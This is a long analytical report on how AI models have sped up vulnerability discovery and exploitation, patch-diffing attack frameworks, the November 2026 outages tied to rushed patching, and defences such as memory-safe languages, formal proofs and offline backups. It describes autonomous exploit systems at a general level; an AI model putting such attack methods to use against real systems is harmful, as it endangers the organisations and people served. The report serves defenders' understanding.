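The best evidence is about speed. In several of the ConnectWise attacks, Storm-0940 gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Canadian officials reported the same figure for incidents they handled, but these may be some of the same attacks. Italy separately reported that agents had compromised large numbers of systems within hours. The agencies don't publish comparable times for attackers without AI, so we can't tell how much faster the agents are.

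The volume of attacks has probably risen too, but it's hard to say how much of the rise is due to AI. According to Greig, companies that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than last year. Those figures don't separate attacks that used AI from the rest. The Swiss NCSC found that the number of AI agents like ARTEX reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October, but that figure doesn't measure attacks.

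Attackers show little sign of using new ways to get in. CISA finds that the frameworks change neither the attackers' methods nor the vulnerabilities they target, and the NCSC says none of the weaknesses it has seen exploited are new. The weaknesses include passwords that developers left in shared code and services that require no login. In a possible exception, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had apparently used a framework called Cairn to discover a zero-day while breaching several Asian universities.

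Attackers have so far done much less with AI than the laboratory results show is possible, where Mythos Preview found thousands of serious new vulnerabilities. Software makers are already fixing many more flaws than before, but at the start of November, experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Attackers have little need for zero-days while old flaws and weak passwords still work. The models they can get cheaply are also weaker than the best ones.

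Less skilled people may now be able to carry out large attacks. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. But Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals are still working out how to run frameworks like ARTEX, and that some on Russian-language forums are asking for tutors. He is watching for paid services that would run the frameworks for them, like those that already exist for ransomware.

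Physical harm has been limited so far. The clearest case in which AI is known to have contributed is the attacks on American water systems, which affected water pressure in some towns. The British power plant was shut for longer, and the attacks on European freezers caused fires, but nobody has shown that AI contributed to either.

Many of the known attackers were not trying to disrupt anything. The groups that Microsoft and CrowdStrike described mostly wanted access and information. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, so groups that spy will probably keep spying, even with faster tools. Their restraint is weak evidence of what an attacker with the same access could do to a water or power company if it wanted to disrupt service.

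## Can flaws be fixed before they are exploited, without breaking services?

Most attackers known to have used AI in 2026 got in through weaknesses that were already public. A patch stops such an attack if the system's owner installs it in time. But many organisations take months to install patches. When American banks and agencies hurried to install them in November 2026, the patches seem to have brought down some of their systems.

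### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher discovers that a hospital's booking page lets one patient open another's visits. The researcher confirms the flaw and reports it privately to the supplier, so that attackers don't learn of it before a patch exists. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, usually includes a deadline for publishing the flaw, because some suppliers would otherwise ignore the report. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, gives suppliers 90 days to release a patch. If they meet that deadline, it waits another 30 days before publishing so that customers can install the patch.

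The supplier's engineers reproduce the flaw, add the missing check, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program and test the result. They then release the patch with a short notice of what it fixes. The hospital's staff have to see the notice and work out whether they run the affected version. They should then try the patch on a spare copy of the system and find an hour when reception can manage without bookings. If the flaw is in a code library, each company whose program uses it may have to release an update before the hospital can start.

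AI has sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities much more than the later steps. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck said the year's total had reached 100,000 by mid-November (The Straits Times, 2026, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*).

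Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. By April, suppliers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it found, partly because the model was new and people had to check its reports before suppliers could act on them. Anthropic later reported that the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). This figure doesn't measure how many were fixed, and each new discovery adds to the repairs still to be made.

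Suppliers' releases are a better guide to the pace of repair. Microsoft broke its own record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026). Its October release, also a record, fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, 2026). Its November release fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. That multiple is higher than October's only because Microsoft fixed so few flaws that month in 2025.

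These totals don't show how many of the flaws an AI model found, and customers still have to install each patch. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by Mythos, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). A small hospital has only a handful of people to deal with many of the same Microsoft patches.

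### How a patch gives away the flaw

A patch changes the code, and anyone who has both versions can compare them. The new version of the booking page has a line that checks the patient's identity. An attacker who sees that the old version lacks this line knows that any hospital still running that version is open to attack.

Anyone can usually read the change that fixes a flaw in an open-source program. For commercial programs, attackers compare the machine code from before and after the fix, which used to take an expert. A supplier can hide the fix among unrelated changes or describe it vaguely. But a vague description gives customers less reason to install it quickly, and hiding a fix works less well against an AI model that can read every change.

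In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had automated this comparison. Its researchers found an AI system called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed. The system continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it without waiting for a person. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets.

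The same server held data stolen from victims, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the data doesn't prove that the AI's exploits worked. According to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Google found that some AI-generated exploits failed and didn't disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked.

A case involving PaperCut, which makes software for managing office printers, is better evidence of speed. In late August, attackers exploited two zero-day flaws in PaperCut's servers. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, attackers began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, believes those attackers also built their exploits with language models. They gained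 administrator control of one victim's Windows network within minutes.

Disclosure probably helped more attackers exploit the flaw, but keeping quiet would have left customers defenceless against the attackers who already knew about it. That is why suppliers publish patches even though doing so reveals the flaw.

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to study patches than to search for zero-days, because the patch, the notice and any sample code show them where to look. One example is a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which companies use to control remote access to their computers. An AI agent built by the research company Hacktron AI found the flaw on its own. According to Greig, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were within seven days. The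 discovery let BeyondTrust fix its product, but it also exposed customers who were slow to install the fix.

### Three days to attack, 87 days to repair

Estimates of how quickly attackers act vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) draws on attacks its software detected on working servers. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median of 272 days using CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

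| Source | Exploited flaws counted | Share exploited within about a week | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, in Pogorelec | 43 high or critical flaws, third quarter of 2026 | 71% | Average of three days |
| CrowdSec | 332 flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 63% | 36% within a day |
| Heaton | 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue | 23% | 47% took more than a year |

Much of the difference comes from the samples. If even one of Rapid7's 43 flaws had been a year old when attackers first used it, the average would have been above eight days, so Rapid7's sample must consist almost entirely of new flaws. CISA's catalogue, by contrast, began in late 2021 and took in many flaws that were already years old. Heaton also measured the time until CISA listed each flaw, and CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack.

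Both results are useful to a hospital. If attackers are going to use a new flaw soon, they will probably start within days, but a flaw they have ignored for a year may still become dangerous. In 12.9% of Heaton's cases, exploitation was confirmed by the day the flaw was published, so even a very fast patch might have come too late.

Organisations install patches much more slowly than the quickest attackers exploit flaws. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, compared with 107 days for other flaws. The data came from February 2026 and covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so it mostly predates the surge in patches. Repair times may have risen or fallen since then.

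Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports figures from the security company Detectify that look even worse. Across 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of unfixed critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. But a count of unfixed flaws exaggerates the usual delay, because it will probably miss flaws that staff fix within a day, while a flaw ignored for a year appears in every survey taken that year.

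So far, attackers have exploited only a small share of the vulnerabilities that researchers disclose. Of the 100,000 in Bressers's count, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. Google, which counts more strictly, found 141 exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, less than the rise in disclosures during the same eight months. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 said in October that a matching explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Some of this year's flaws will be exploited later, so the 1.4% will grow.

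### The outages of 12 to 17 November

Within six days in November, failures hit several of America's largest banks and technology companies, its air traffic and an intelligence agency. Officials said the failures were not caused by an attack, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin expressed "98 percent certainty" of this, according to Tangermann. People with access to the institutions attributed some, but not all, of the failures to rushed patches.

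| Institution | What failed | Who tied it to rushed patches |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Internal network for classified communications | A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team, and reportedly the NSA itself in private talks with Congress |
| Bank of America | Banking services | Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, and Warner's spokesperson |
| JPMorgan Chase | Customers' access to their money | Warner's spokesperson, speaking of the banks together |
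| Wells Fargo | Banking services | Warner's spokesperson, speaking of the banks together |
| Microsoft | Email for millions of users | No specific attribution |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights nationwide, which the agency halted | No specific attribution |
| Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | No specific attribution |

Moynihan is the strongest source because he spoke publicly about his own bank. On 24 November, he blamed the recent glitches on real-time security patching prompted by AI and assured customers that their money was safe (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). But a bank has a reason to prefer this explanation, because it makes an outage look like a side effect of being careful.

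Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had temporarily overwhelmed their systems, according to three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for". None of these accounts identifies the patch that failed or the test that would have caught the failure.

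Most of the institutions involved blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. An upgrade can be a security patch, a new feature or a replacement for old equipment, so this doesn't show that AI-found flaws had anything to do with the failures at Microsoft, the FAA or Apple. Mullin's broader explanation, which could cover several cases, was that organisations were putting new technology on top of very old computer systems.

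Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress on 18 November that there was no indication the outages were related. That could be true even if patching caused many of them, because banks under the same pressure to patch could each have broken their own systems in the same week without any shared component failing. If so, buying from different suppliers would have protected them less than it does against a faulty update like CrowdStrike's.

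### Fast release or staged rollout

Suppose 300 fixes arrive at a bank each week and its staff can test 200, so the backlog grows by 100 a week. After half a year, 2,600 fixes are waiting, and if staff test them in the order they arrive, a new one waits 13 weeks. That gives attackers plenty of time to compare the old and new code.

More careful testing would lengthen the wait, and even tested patches sometimes fail. If each of the 200 patches has a 0.5% chance of breaking a service, then every week there is a 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63%, chance that at least one of them does.

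The bank could clear its queue by installing all 300 patches with less testing. If that doubled the risk for each to 1%, the chance of at least one failure would rise to about 95%, and the average would go from one failure a week to three.

These calculations assume that each patch works or fails independently, but patches can also conflict with each other. Two hundred patches make 19,900 pairs, far more than anyone can test. In the Reuters report republished by The Straits Times, Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, a company that tests systems by attacking them, said that emergency patches are installed within hours, often without full testing. He said they change kernels and network components that everything else depends on.

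A staged rollout doesn't change the 63%, but it makes each failure smaller. If the bank has 50,000 computers and patches 1% of them first, a bad patch breaks 500. The other 49,500 stay vulnerable while staff watch for problems. A week-long rollout would finish too late for most of the flaws in Rapid7's sample.

Most patches are not that urgent, however. At VulnCheck's rate of 1.4%, about four of the bank's 300 weekly fixes would fix a flaw that attackers are known to have used anywhere, and the chance of their using it against this bank within a week is much smaller. If the 0.5% is at all realistic, rushing an ordinary patch onto every machine could easily cause more trouble than it prevents.

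The bank needs to move fast on the few flaws that attackers are likely to use, and some of these are fairly easy to recognise. Of the 43 flaws that Rapid7 tracked, 34 could be exploited without logging in or tricking a user into doing anything. If an internet-facing machine has a flaw like that, staff have good reason to test the patch on a few computers for an hour and install it everywhere the same day. They can also block access to the vulnerable service while they test, although protective changes carry risks too, as Cloudflare's failure in December 2025 showed.

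Some systems don't allow this compromise. A bank may run its central ledger as one live system, so staff can't patch 1% of it first. They need a realistic copy to test on and a quick way to return to the old version.

For ordinary computers, speed and caution conflict less than they seem to. A week-long staged rollout is a small part of an 87-day delay. Most of the delay comes before the rollout, when staff have yet to notice the patch, test it or find a time to install it. An organisation that shortened this wait could still stage nearly all its patches and be protected much sooner than most are now.

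### Poor implementation or a passing cost?

Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the November outages were "a failure of implementation". An AI model can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it will affect. John Cosgrove, a security consultant, thinks the mistake came earlier, when banks concentrated on using AI to cut costs and let technical problems build up, which left them unable to keep up with the changes AI now brings.

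Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes online safety, sees the outages as part of a necessary phase. He expects the discovery and patching of flaws to peak and then decline as developers fix the underlying problems. He compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse. Google Cloud's chief operating officer made a similar forecast in April in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026). He expected AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk".

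Steinhauer's comparison partly supports Shah. A highway department can announce a closure and plan a detour, whereas Chase's customers simply had trouble reaching their money. A surge in patches can be temporary and still be badly managed. Shah's criticism is more useful to a bank today because the bank can change how it tests and releases patches but can't control how many flaws AI finds.

It is too early to tell whether the surge has peaked. Microsoft's total fell from about 1,400 fixes in October to a little over 1,200 in November, but one month's fall is weak evidence of a peak. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, expects the race between attackers and defenders to continue as models improve. A better model may find flaws that the last one missed, and developers keep writing new code with new flaws. The bell curve is most plausible for old software that rarely changes, as long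 as somebody still maintains it.

Even if Steinhauer is right, the backlog will outlast the peak. Suppose the number of fixes reaching the bank falls from 300 a week to 150 after half a year. Staff who can test 200 a week will then reduce the backlog by only 50 a week, so clearing the 2,600 fixes already waiting will take another year.

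## What makes critical software withstand attack and recover?

The bank with 2,600 fixes waiting will catch up only if suppliers send it fewer new ones. That depends partly on whether searchers can find all the vulnerabilities in a program. If they can, AI searches could eventually make old software much safer. Otherwise, organisations will depend more on software that rules out whole kinds of flaw, on barriers that contain intruders, and on ways to keep working after a failure.

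### Do vulnerabilities run out?

Researchers were arguing about this twenty years ago, when people searched for flaws mostly by hand. In the simplest model, searchers find flaws at a rate proportional to the number left, so reports about any one version of a program should become rarer over time. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this decline in four operating systems. Only one showed it, and other factors might explain that decline.

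Rescorla's doubt matters because publishing a flaw also helps attackers. Keeping it secret does no harm unless an attacker finds it too. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (*private* + *public*) > *public*

Here *p* is the chance that attackers would find the flaw independently, *private* is the damage they would do while only they knew of it, and *public* is the damage after publication. Suppose the public damage is $1 million. If *p* is 10%, publishing is worthwhile only if the private damage would exceed $9 million, but if *p* is 50%, that threshold falls to $1 million. In a program with an almost endless supply of flaws, *p* is tiny, because an attacker searching the same code will nearly always find a different flaw.

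Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the test on OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They searched the system's old source code to find when each of 140 flaws first appeared. Of these, 87 were already there when the study period began in May 1998. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the seven and a half years and 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

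The decline was slow, though. Among the old flaws that people eventually reported, half went unreported for more than two and a half years. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so reports could have fallen because searchers lost interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

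The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found dates from 1998, so it went undetected through nearly all of Ozment and Schechter's study period and two more decades of searching. The same thousand runs produced several dozen other findings. Some may be minor or in newer code, so we can't subtract them from the estimated 42. But they suggest that reports can fall because searchers have found most of what their current methods can find, and that a better method can then uncover many more flaws.

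### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, measured something close to Rescorla's *p*. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had rare access to data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit and its vulnerability lasted 6.9 years before becoming public. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile within a year. If that is typical, a defender who fixes a flaw seldom takes one away from an attacker.

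Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) were more worried about stockpiles. In *Taking Stock*, they estimated that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year could be flaws that the US government already knew about and had kept secret. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a small share of a large stockpile can be a large share of the few zero-days that investigators detect. The higher estimate also depends on a guess about how many flaws the National Security Agency was using.

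AI may make such overlaps more common, because attackers and defenders who give similar models the same source code will probably find more of the same flaws than people working by hand did. That would raise *p* and make each repair more valuable, as long as defenders search first and customers install the patches.

### What the Firefox searches show

Firefox is the best recent test of whether a program's security flaws run out, because several AI models have searched it in turn. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, fixed 258 security flaws in all of 2025, according to monthly figures reproduced by Willison, and 423 in April 2026 alone. Mythos Preview found 271 of these in its search of a single release, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, and one was 20 years old.

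Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said the defects were "finite" and that defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla's engineers were more cautious in May, when they wrote that they had not yet run out of defects to find. Their searches still focused on particular files.

The first big search of Firefox left serious flaws behind. In November, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had helped find another 81 unknown flaws, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that all 81 were high severity and that the model also showed 30 known problems were worse than Mozilla had thought.

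The 81 flaws are fewer than half of the 180 that Mythos Preview found. We would expect a drop if flaws were running out, but a smaller search would also find fewer. Some of the 81 may also be in code written after April.

Mozilla's later totals don't settle the matter. An update in late September fixed 76 flaws, according to *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026). Firefox 159, released in October, had 167 security fixes, dozens of them for flaws found with OpenAI's tools, according to *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (TecStudio, 2026). Both totals are far above the 2025 average of about 21 a month. But Mozilla has sped up its releases and now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw its own staff find, instead of grouping them. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn in *Firefox Security &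 Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that such counts are not a reliable measure of security.

A better test would be to run two independent searches on the same unpatched version and count the flaws that both find. Suppose each search finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 flaws that such searches can find (100 × 100 ÷ 50). If only five are the same, the estimate rises to about 2,000. Two AI models may have similar blind spots, which would make both estimates too low. The published Firefox results can't be used for this comparison because Mozilla was already patching the flaws found by the first model while the second was searching.

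Searching on this scale also takes more staff time than a library with one volunteer maintainer can provide. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring. By late November, the Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*.

### Removing a whole kind of flaw

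One design change in Firefox stopped attacks that Mozilla's engineers had never seen. Outside researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox several times by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla froze prototypes by default so that nobody could alter them. Mozilla's logs record that when the AI model Mythos Preview searched for ways out of the sandbox in 2026, it tried this route many times and failed.

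Memory-safe programming languages do this on a larger scale. In C and C++, programmers have to prevent memory errors themselves. In a language such as Rust, the compiler rejects many programs that could cause them, and checks made while the program runs stop most of the rest. If CrowdStrike's sensor had been written in ordinary Rust code, its list would still have been one item too short, but trying to read past its end would have caused a controlled error. In a kernel driver, even a controlled error can crash the machine if no code handles it.

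Google has published the longest record of results, from its Android phone system. Around 2019, it began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. By late 2025, Google had found one potential memory flaw in about five million lines of Rust and fixed it before release.

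Google also protected Android in other ways in those years, so the new languages may not explain the whole decline in flaws. But the flaws declined as the new code grew, and the difference between Rust and the older languages is too large for better testing to explain easily.

Android improved a lot even though most of its old C and C++ code was still there. Google says this is because most memory flaws are in new code, while people gradually find and fix those in old code. Ozment and Schechter saw a similar gradual decline in reports of OpenBSD's old flaws, although most of the flaws in their study were in the original code. AI searches have found serious flaws in code that is decades old, which makes this pattern less reassuring. But they can also help Google fix the flaws in Android's old code faster, since it can still send patches to supported phones.

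Rewriting all the old code would be safer still, but Ciocarlie and colleagues note that this has usually cost more than it was worth. They expect AI agents to make it cheaper. But a rewritten program can contain new mistakes, and an old hospital system may depend on undocumented quirks.

Memory-safe languages also let programmers bypass their protections. Software that controls hardware sometimes has to handle raw memory directly, and Rust allows this in sections marked "unsafe". Carlini and colleagues report that the flaw Mythos Preview found in software for separating cloud customers was in an operation of this kind, even though the program was written in a memory-safe language. No language can detect that a booking page is missing a check on who is making the request.

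### What a mathematical proof covers

Testing shows that a program works on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. A small, well-studied program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

Until recently, formally verifying software took so much work that few organisations tried it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. In one exercise, DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a team of hackers access to one section of an uncrewed helicopter's computer, which ran on seL4. They could not break out of that section to reach the flight controls.

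In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some libraries, Claude first had to fix flaws that made the properties false.

These proofs are narrower than "123 secure libraries" would suggest. One of Anthropic's examples concerns a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an openly published design. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each part of that statement is a limit:

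- A single-threaded program does one thing at a time. The proof does not cover timing errors between tasks that run together, which are the kind that SLYP looked for in Windows.
- The proof covers particular test programs. Another program could call the library in a way that they never do.
- The property concerns memory errors. A library could satisfy it and still return the wrong answer or accept a forged password.
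- Inputs above the size limit could still cause an error.

The size limit is a serious weakness. The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, the video library, appears only when a single video frame has at least 65,536 slices, while normal frames have a handful. FFmpeg used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here", so it treated the slice with that number as an empty space. A proof that covered only frames with up to 1,000 slices would have been correct but would have missed the flaw.

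Every proof also depends on assumptions about things outside it, such as the processor and the tools that turn source code into machine code. A proof does not protect against a maintainer who hands an account to an attacker, unless users require a new proof for each release.

Even so, a proof that no input below a certain size can corrupt memory is far stronger than a search that found no such input. The proof will still hold when better AI models appear, as long as the code and the assumptions stay the same. Proofs are most useful for small pieces of code that many systems share or that isolate programs from each other. Nobody has yet published figures on how the 123 libraries fare against real attackers.

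### Can AI write the repairs?

A patch is harder to check than an exploit, because an exploit only has to work once, while a patch has to block every way of using the flaw and leave everything else working. An AI model asked to patch a hospital's booking page could make the page refuse all requests, or it could block only the request in the bug report and miss a slightly different one that exploits the same flaw.

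DARPA tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs, with no human help during the contest. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. No single system matched these combined totals.

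The contest checked patches by trying to trigger the flaw again and by testing the program's normal functions. These checks catch a patch that breaks booking altogether, but they can miss damage to a function that nobody wrote a test for. PatchEval, a benchmark published later in 2025, applied the same two kinds of check to 230 real vulnerabilities, and the best system repaired fewer than a quarter of them. That figure is probably out of date because current models are much better at programming, but it suggests that patching real flaws was harder than the contest made it look.

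Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI tool for fixing security flaws, in October 2025. One of its cases shows why finding the cause of a crash matters. The crash report showed a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements in a document. Adding a check where the program crashed would have left that mistake in place. In the six months before the announcement, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and people reviewed each one before submitting it.

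OpenAI also sent proposed fixes with its Firefox findings and with 304 critical findings in Linux, according to InternetUA. This saves maintainers some work, but they still have to decide whether each fix is right. In open-source projects, about 7% of human-written security patches have failed to fix the vulnerability completely, and nearly 5% have damaged the software in some other way.

Some researchers want systems to repair themselves during an attack, before a person can respond. Ciocarlie and colleagues warn that these repairs can be worse than a crash. For example, a program that continues past a failed identity check may let the attacker in. A hospital would usually be better off if its booking system stopped for an hour than if it kept running and showed patients each other's records.

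### Containing an intruder

Some defences limit what attackers can reach once they get in. Firefox's sandbox, for example, is why most of Mozilla's 180 high-severity flaws were not enough by themselves to let an attacker take over a computer.

Moving security products out of the Windows kernel follows the same idea. If CrowdStrike's faulty file had crashed a program in user mode, Windows could have kept running and received the correction. Microsoft has also introduced Quick Machine Recovery for Windows 11. If a computer can't start, it can connect to the internet from a separate recovery system and download a fix. That could replace many of the repairs that staff had to make in person in 2024. Neither change existed at the time, so the CrowdStrike failure can't show how well they work. The changes also depend on organisations running recent versions of Windows and on security companies rewriting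 their products.

Separating business networks from control systems can limit the damage from an attack without keeping the service running. In May 2021, criminals encrypted computers on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast. There is no evidence that they reached the systems that control the pipeline, but the company shut it for about five days because it couldn't be sure how far the attackers had got. Separation probably prevented physical damage. To keep the service running as well, an operator has to be confident in the barrier and able to work without the systems on the business side, including billing.

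*The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* argues that operators should identify the functions that must not fail and make it impossible to cause the worst failures by digital means. Its author, Steffenson, manages a research programme at Idaho National Laboratory, which has argued for this approach for more than a decade. On a freezer, for example, a mechanical switch could cut the heating above a certain temperature, whatever command the controller sent. An attacker could not change the switch, even with a better AI model. Steffenson argues that such redesigns are becoming cheaper relative to constant digital defence, but he gives no figures.

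### Getting services back

Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly by luck. The company had about 150 copies of the directory that its network used to identify people and machines, and the copies kept each other up to date. This protected the directory if one server failed, but NotPetya reached nearly all the copies at once. One copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Maersk used that copy to rebuild its network in about ten days.

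An offline backup provides that protection by design, which matters because criminals look for backups before they demand a ransom. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to reach their backups, and 57% of those attempts had succeeded.

Recovery can be slow even when the data is available. In May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's public health service. They handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service took until September to restore all its servers. Staff had to clean and check every system and restart the systems in an order that worked. A hospital that has never practised this may not know how long it would take.

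During that time, people have to work without the system. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. They also damaged the firmware of devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers again from the control room. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The operators ran parts of the network manually for months afterwards.

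The aluminium company Norsk Hydro also switched to manual work when ransomware hit it in March 2019. Its smelters kept running, but output fell to about half its normal level in one large division that shapes metal for customers. The company refused to pay the ransom and restored its systems from backups, but the attack still cost it roughly $70 million.

Both had equipment that people could operate by hand and staff who knew how. Many newer services have no manual version. Hospital staff can write appointments on paper for a few days, but a bank can't process millions of card payments that way. AI assistants could make this worse if hospitals stop training staff to do the work the assistants have taken over.

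### Which measures reduce which kind of fragility?

| Measure | What it mainly reduces | Strength of the evidence | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated AI searches | Break-ins | Good that they remove serious flaws, weak that flaws are running out | Products that no longer get patches |
| Memory-safe languages | Break-ins | Strong, from years of Android data | Old C and C++ code that nobody rewrites |
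| Formal proofs | Break-ins, and spread when the proven code separates programs | Very strong for the stated property, thin for real attacks | Anything outside the property, and most closed or abandoned products |
| AI-written patches | Break-ins, by shortening the wait for a fix | Moderate, mostly from contests and benchmarks | Devices that cannot receive updates |
| Security products outside the kernel, with automatic recovery | Spread and recovery time | Weak, since no comparable failure has tested them | Older versions of Windows |
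| Network separation | Spread | Moderate, from real incidents | Services that need constant outside connections |
| Offline backups | Recovery time | Moderate, from real incidents | Damaged firmware, and data newer than the last backup |
| Manual operation | Harm during recovery | Good for power and manufacturing | Services too large or fast for people to run |

The measures with the best evidence for preventing break-ins work mainly on software that somebody still maintains. The owner of a discontinued freezer controller or an old hospital scanner has to rely on separating it from the network, keeping a way to work without it and eventually replacing it. These steps can be expensive, but they don't depend on finding the device's remaining flaws before an attacker does.

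## How large could the damage be?

Backups and manual controls reduce damage mainly by shortening interruptions, so their value depends on what each lost day costs. Published damage estimates range from $500 million for one airline to $16 trillion for the world economy. The smallest figures come from company accounts, and the largest are estimates for hypothetical attacks.

### What the CrowdStrike failure cost

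Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days after CrowdStrike's faulty update. The airline put its lost revenue at $380 million in a regulatory filing, mostly from refunds and compensation (Fox Business, *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*). Passengers' expenses and crew costs added $170 million, and Delta saved $50 million on fuel, for a net cost of about $500 million. United received the same faulty file but recovered sooner and cancelled nearly 1,500 flights, according to Fortune (2024).

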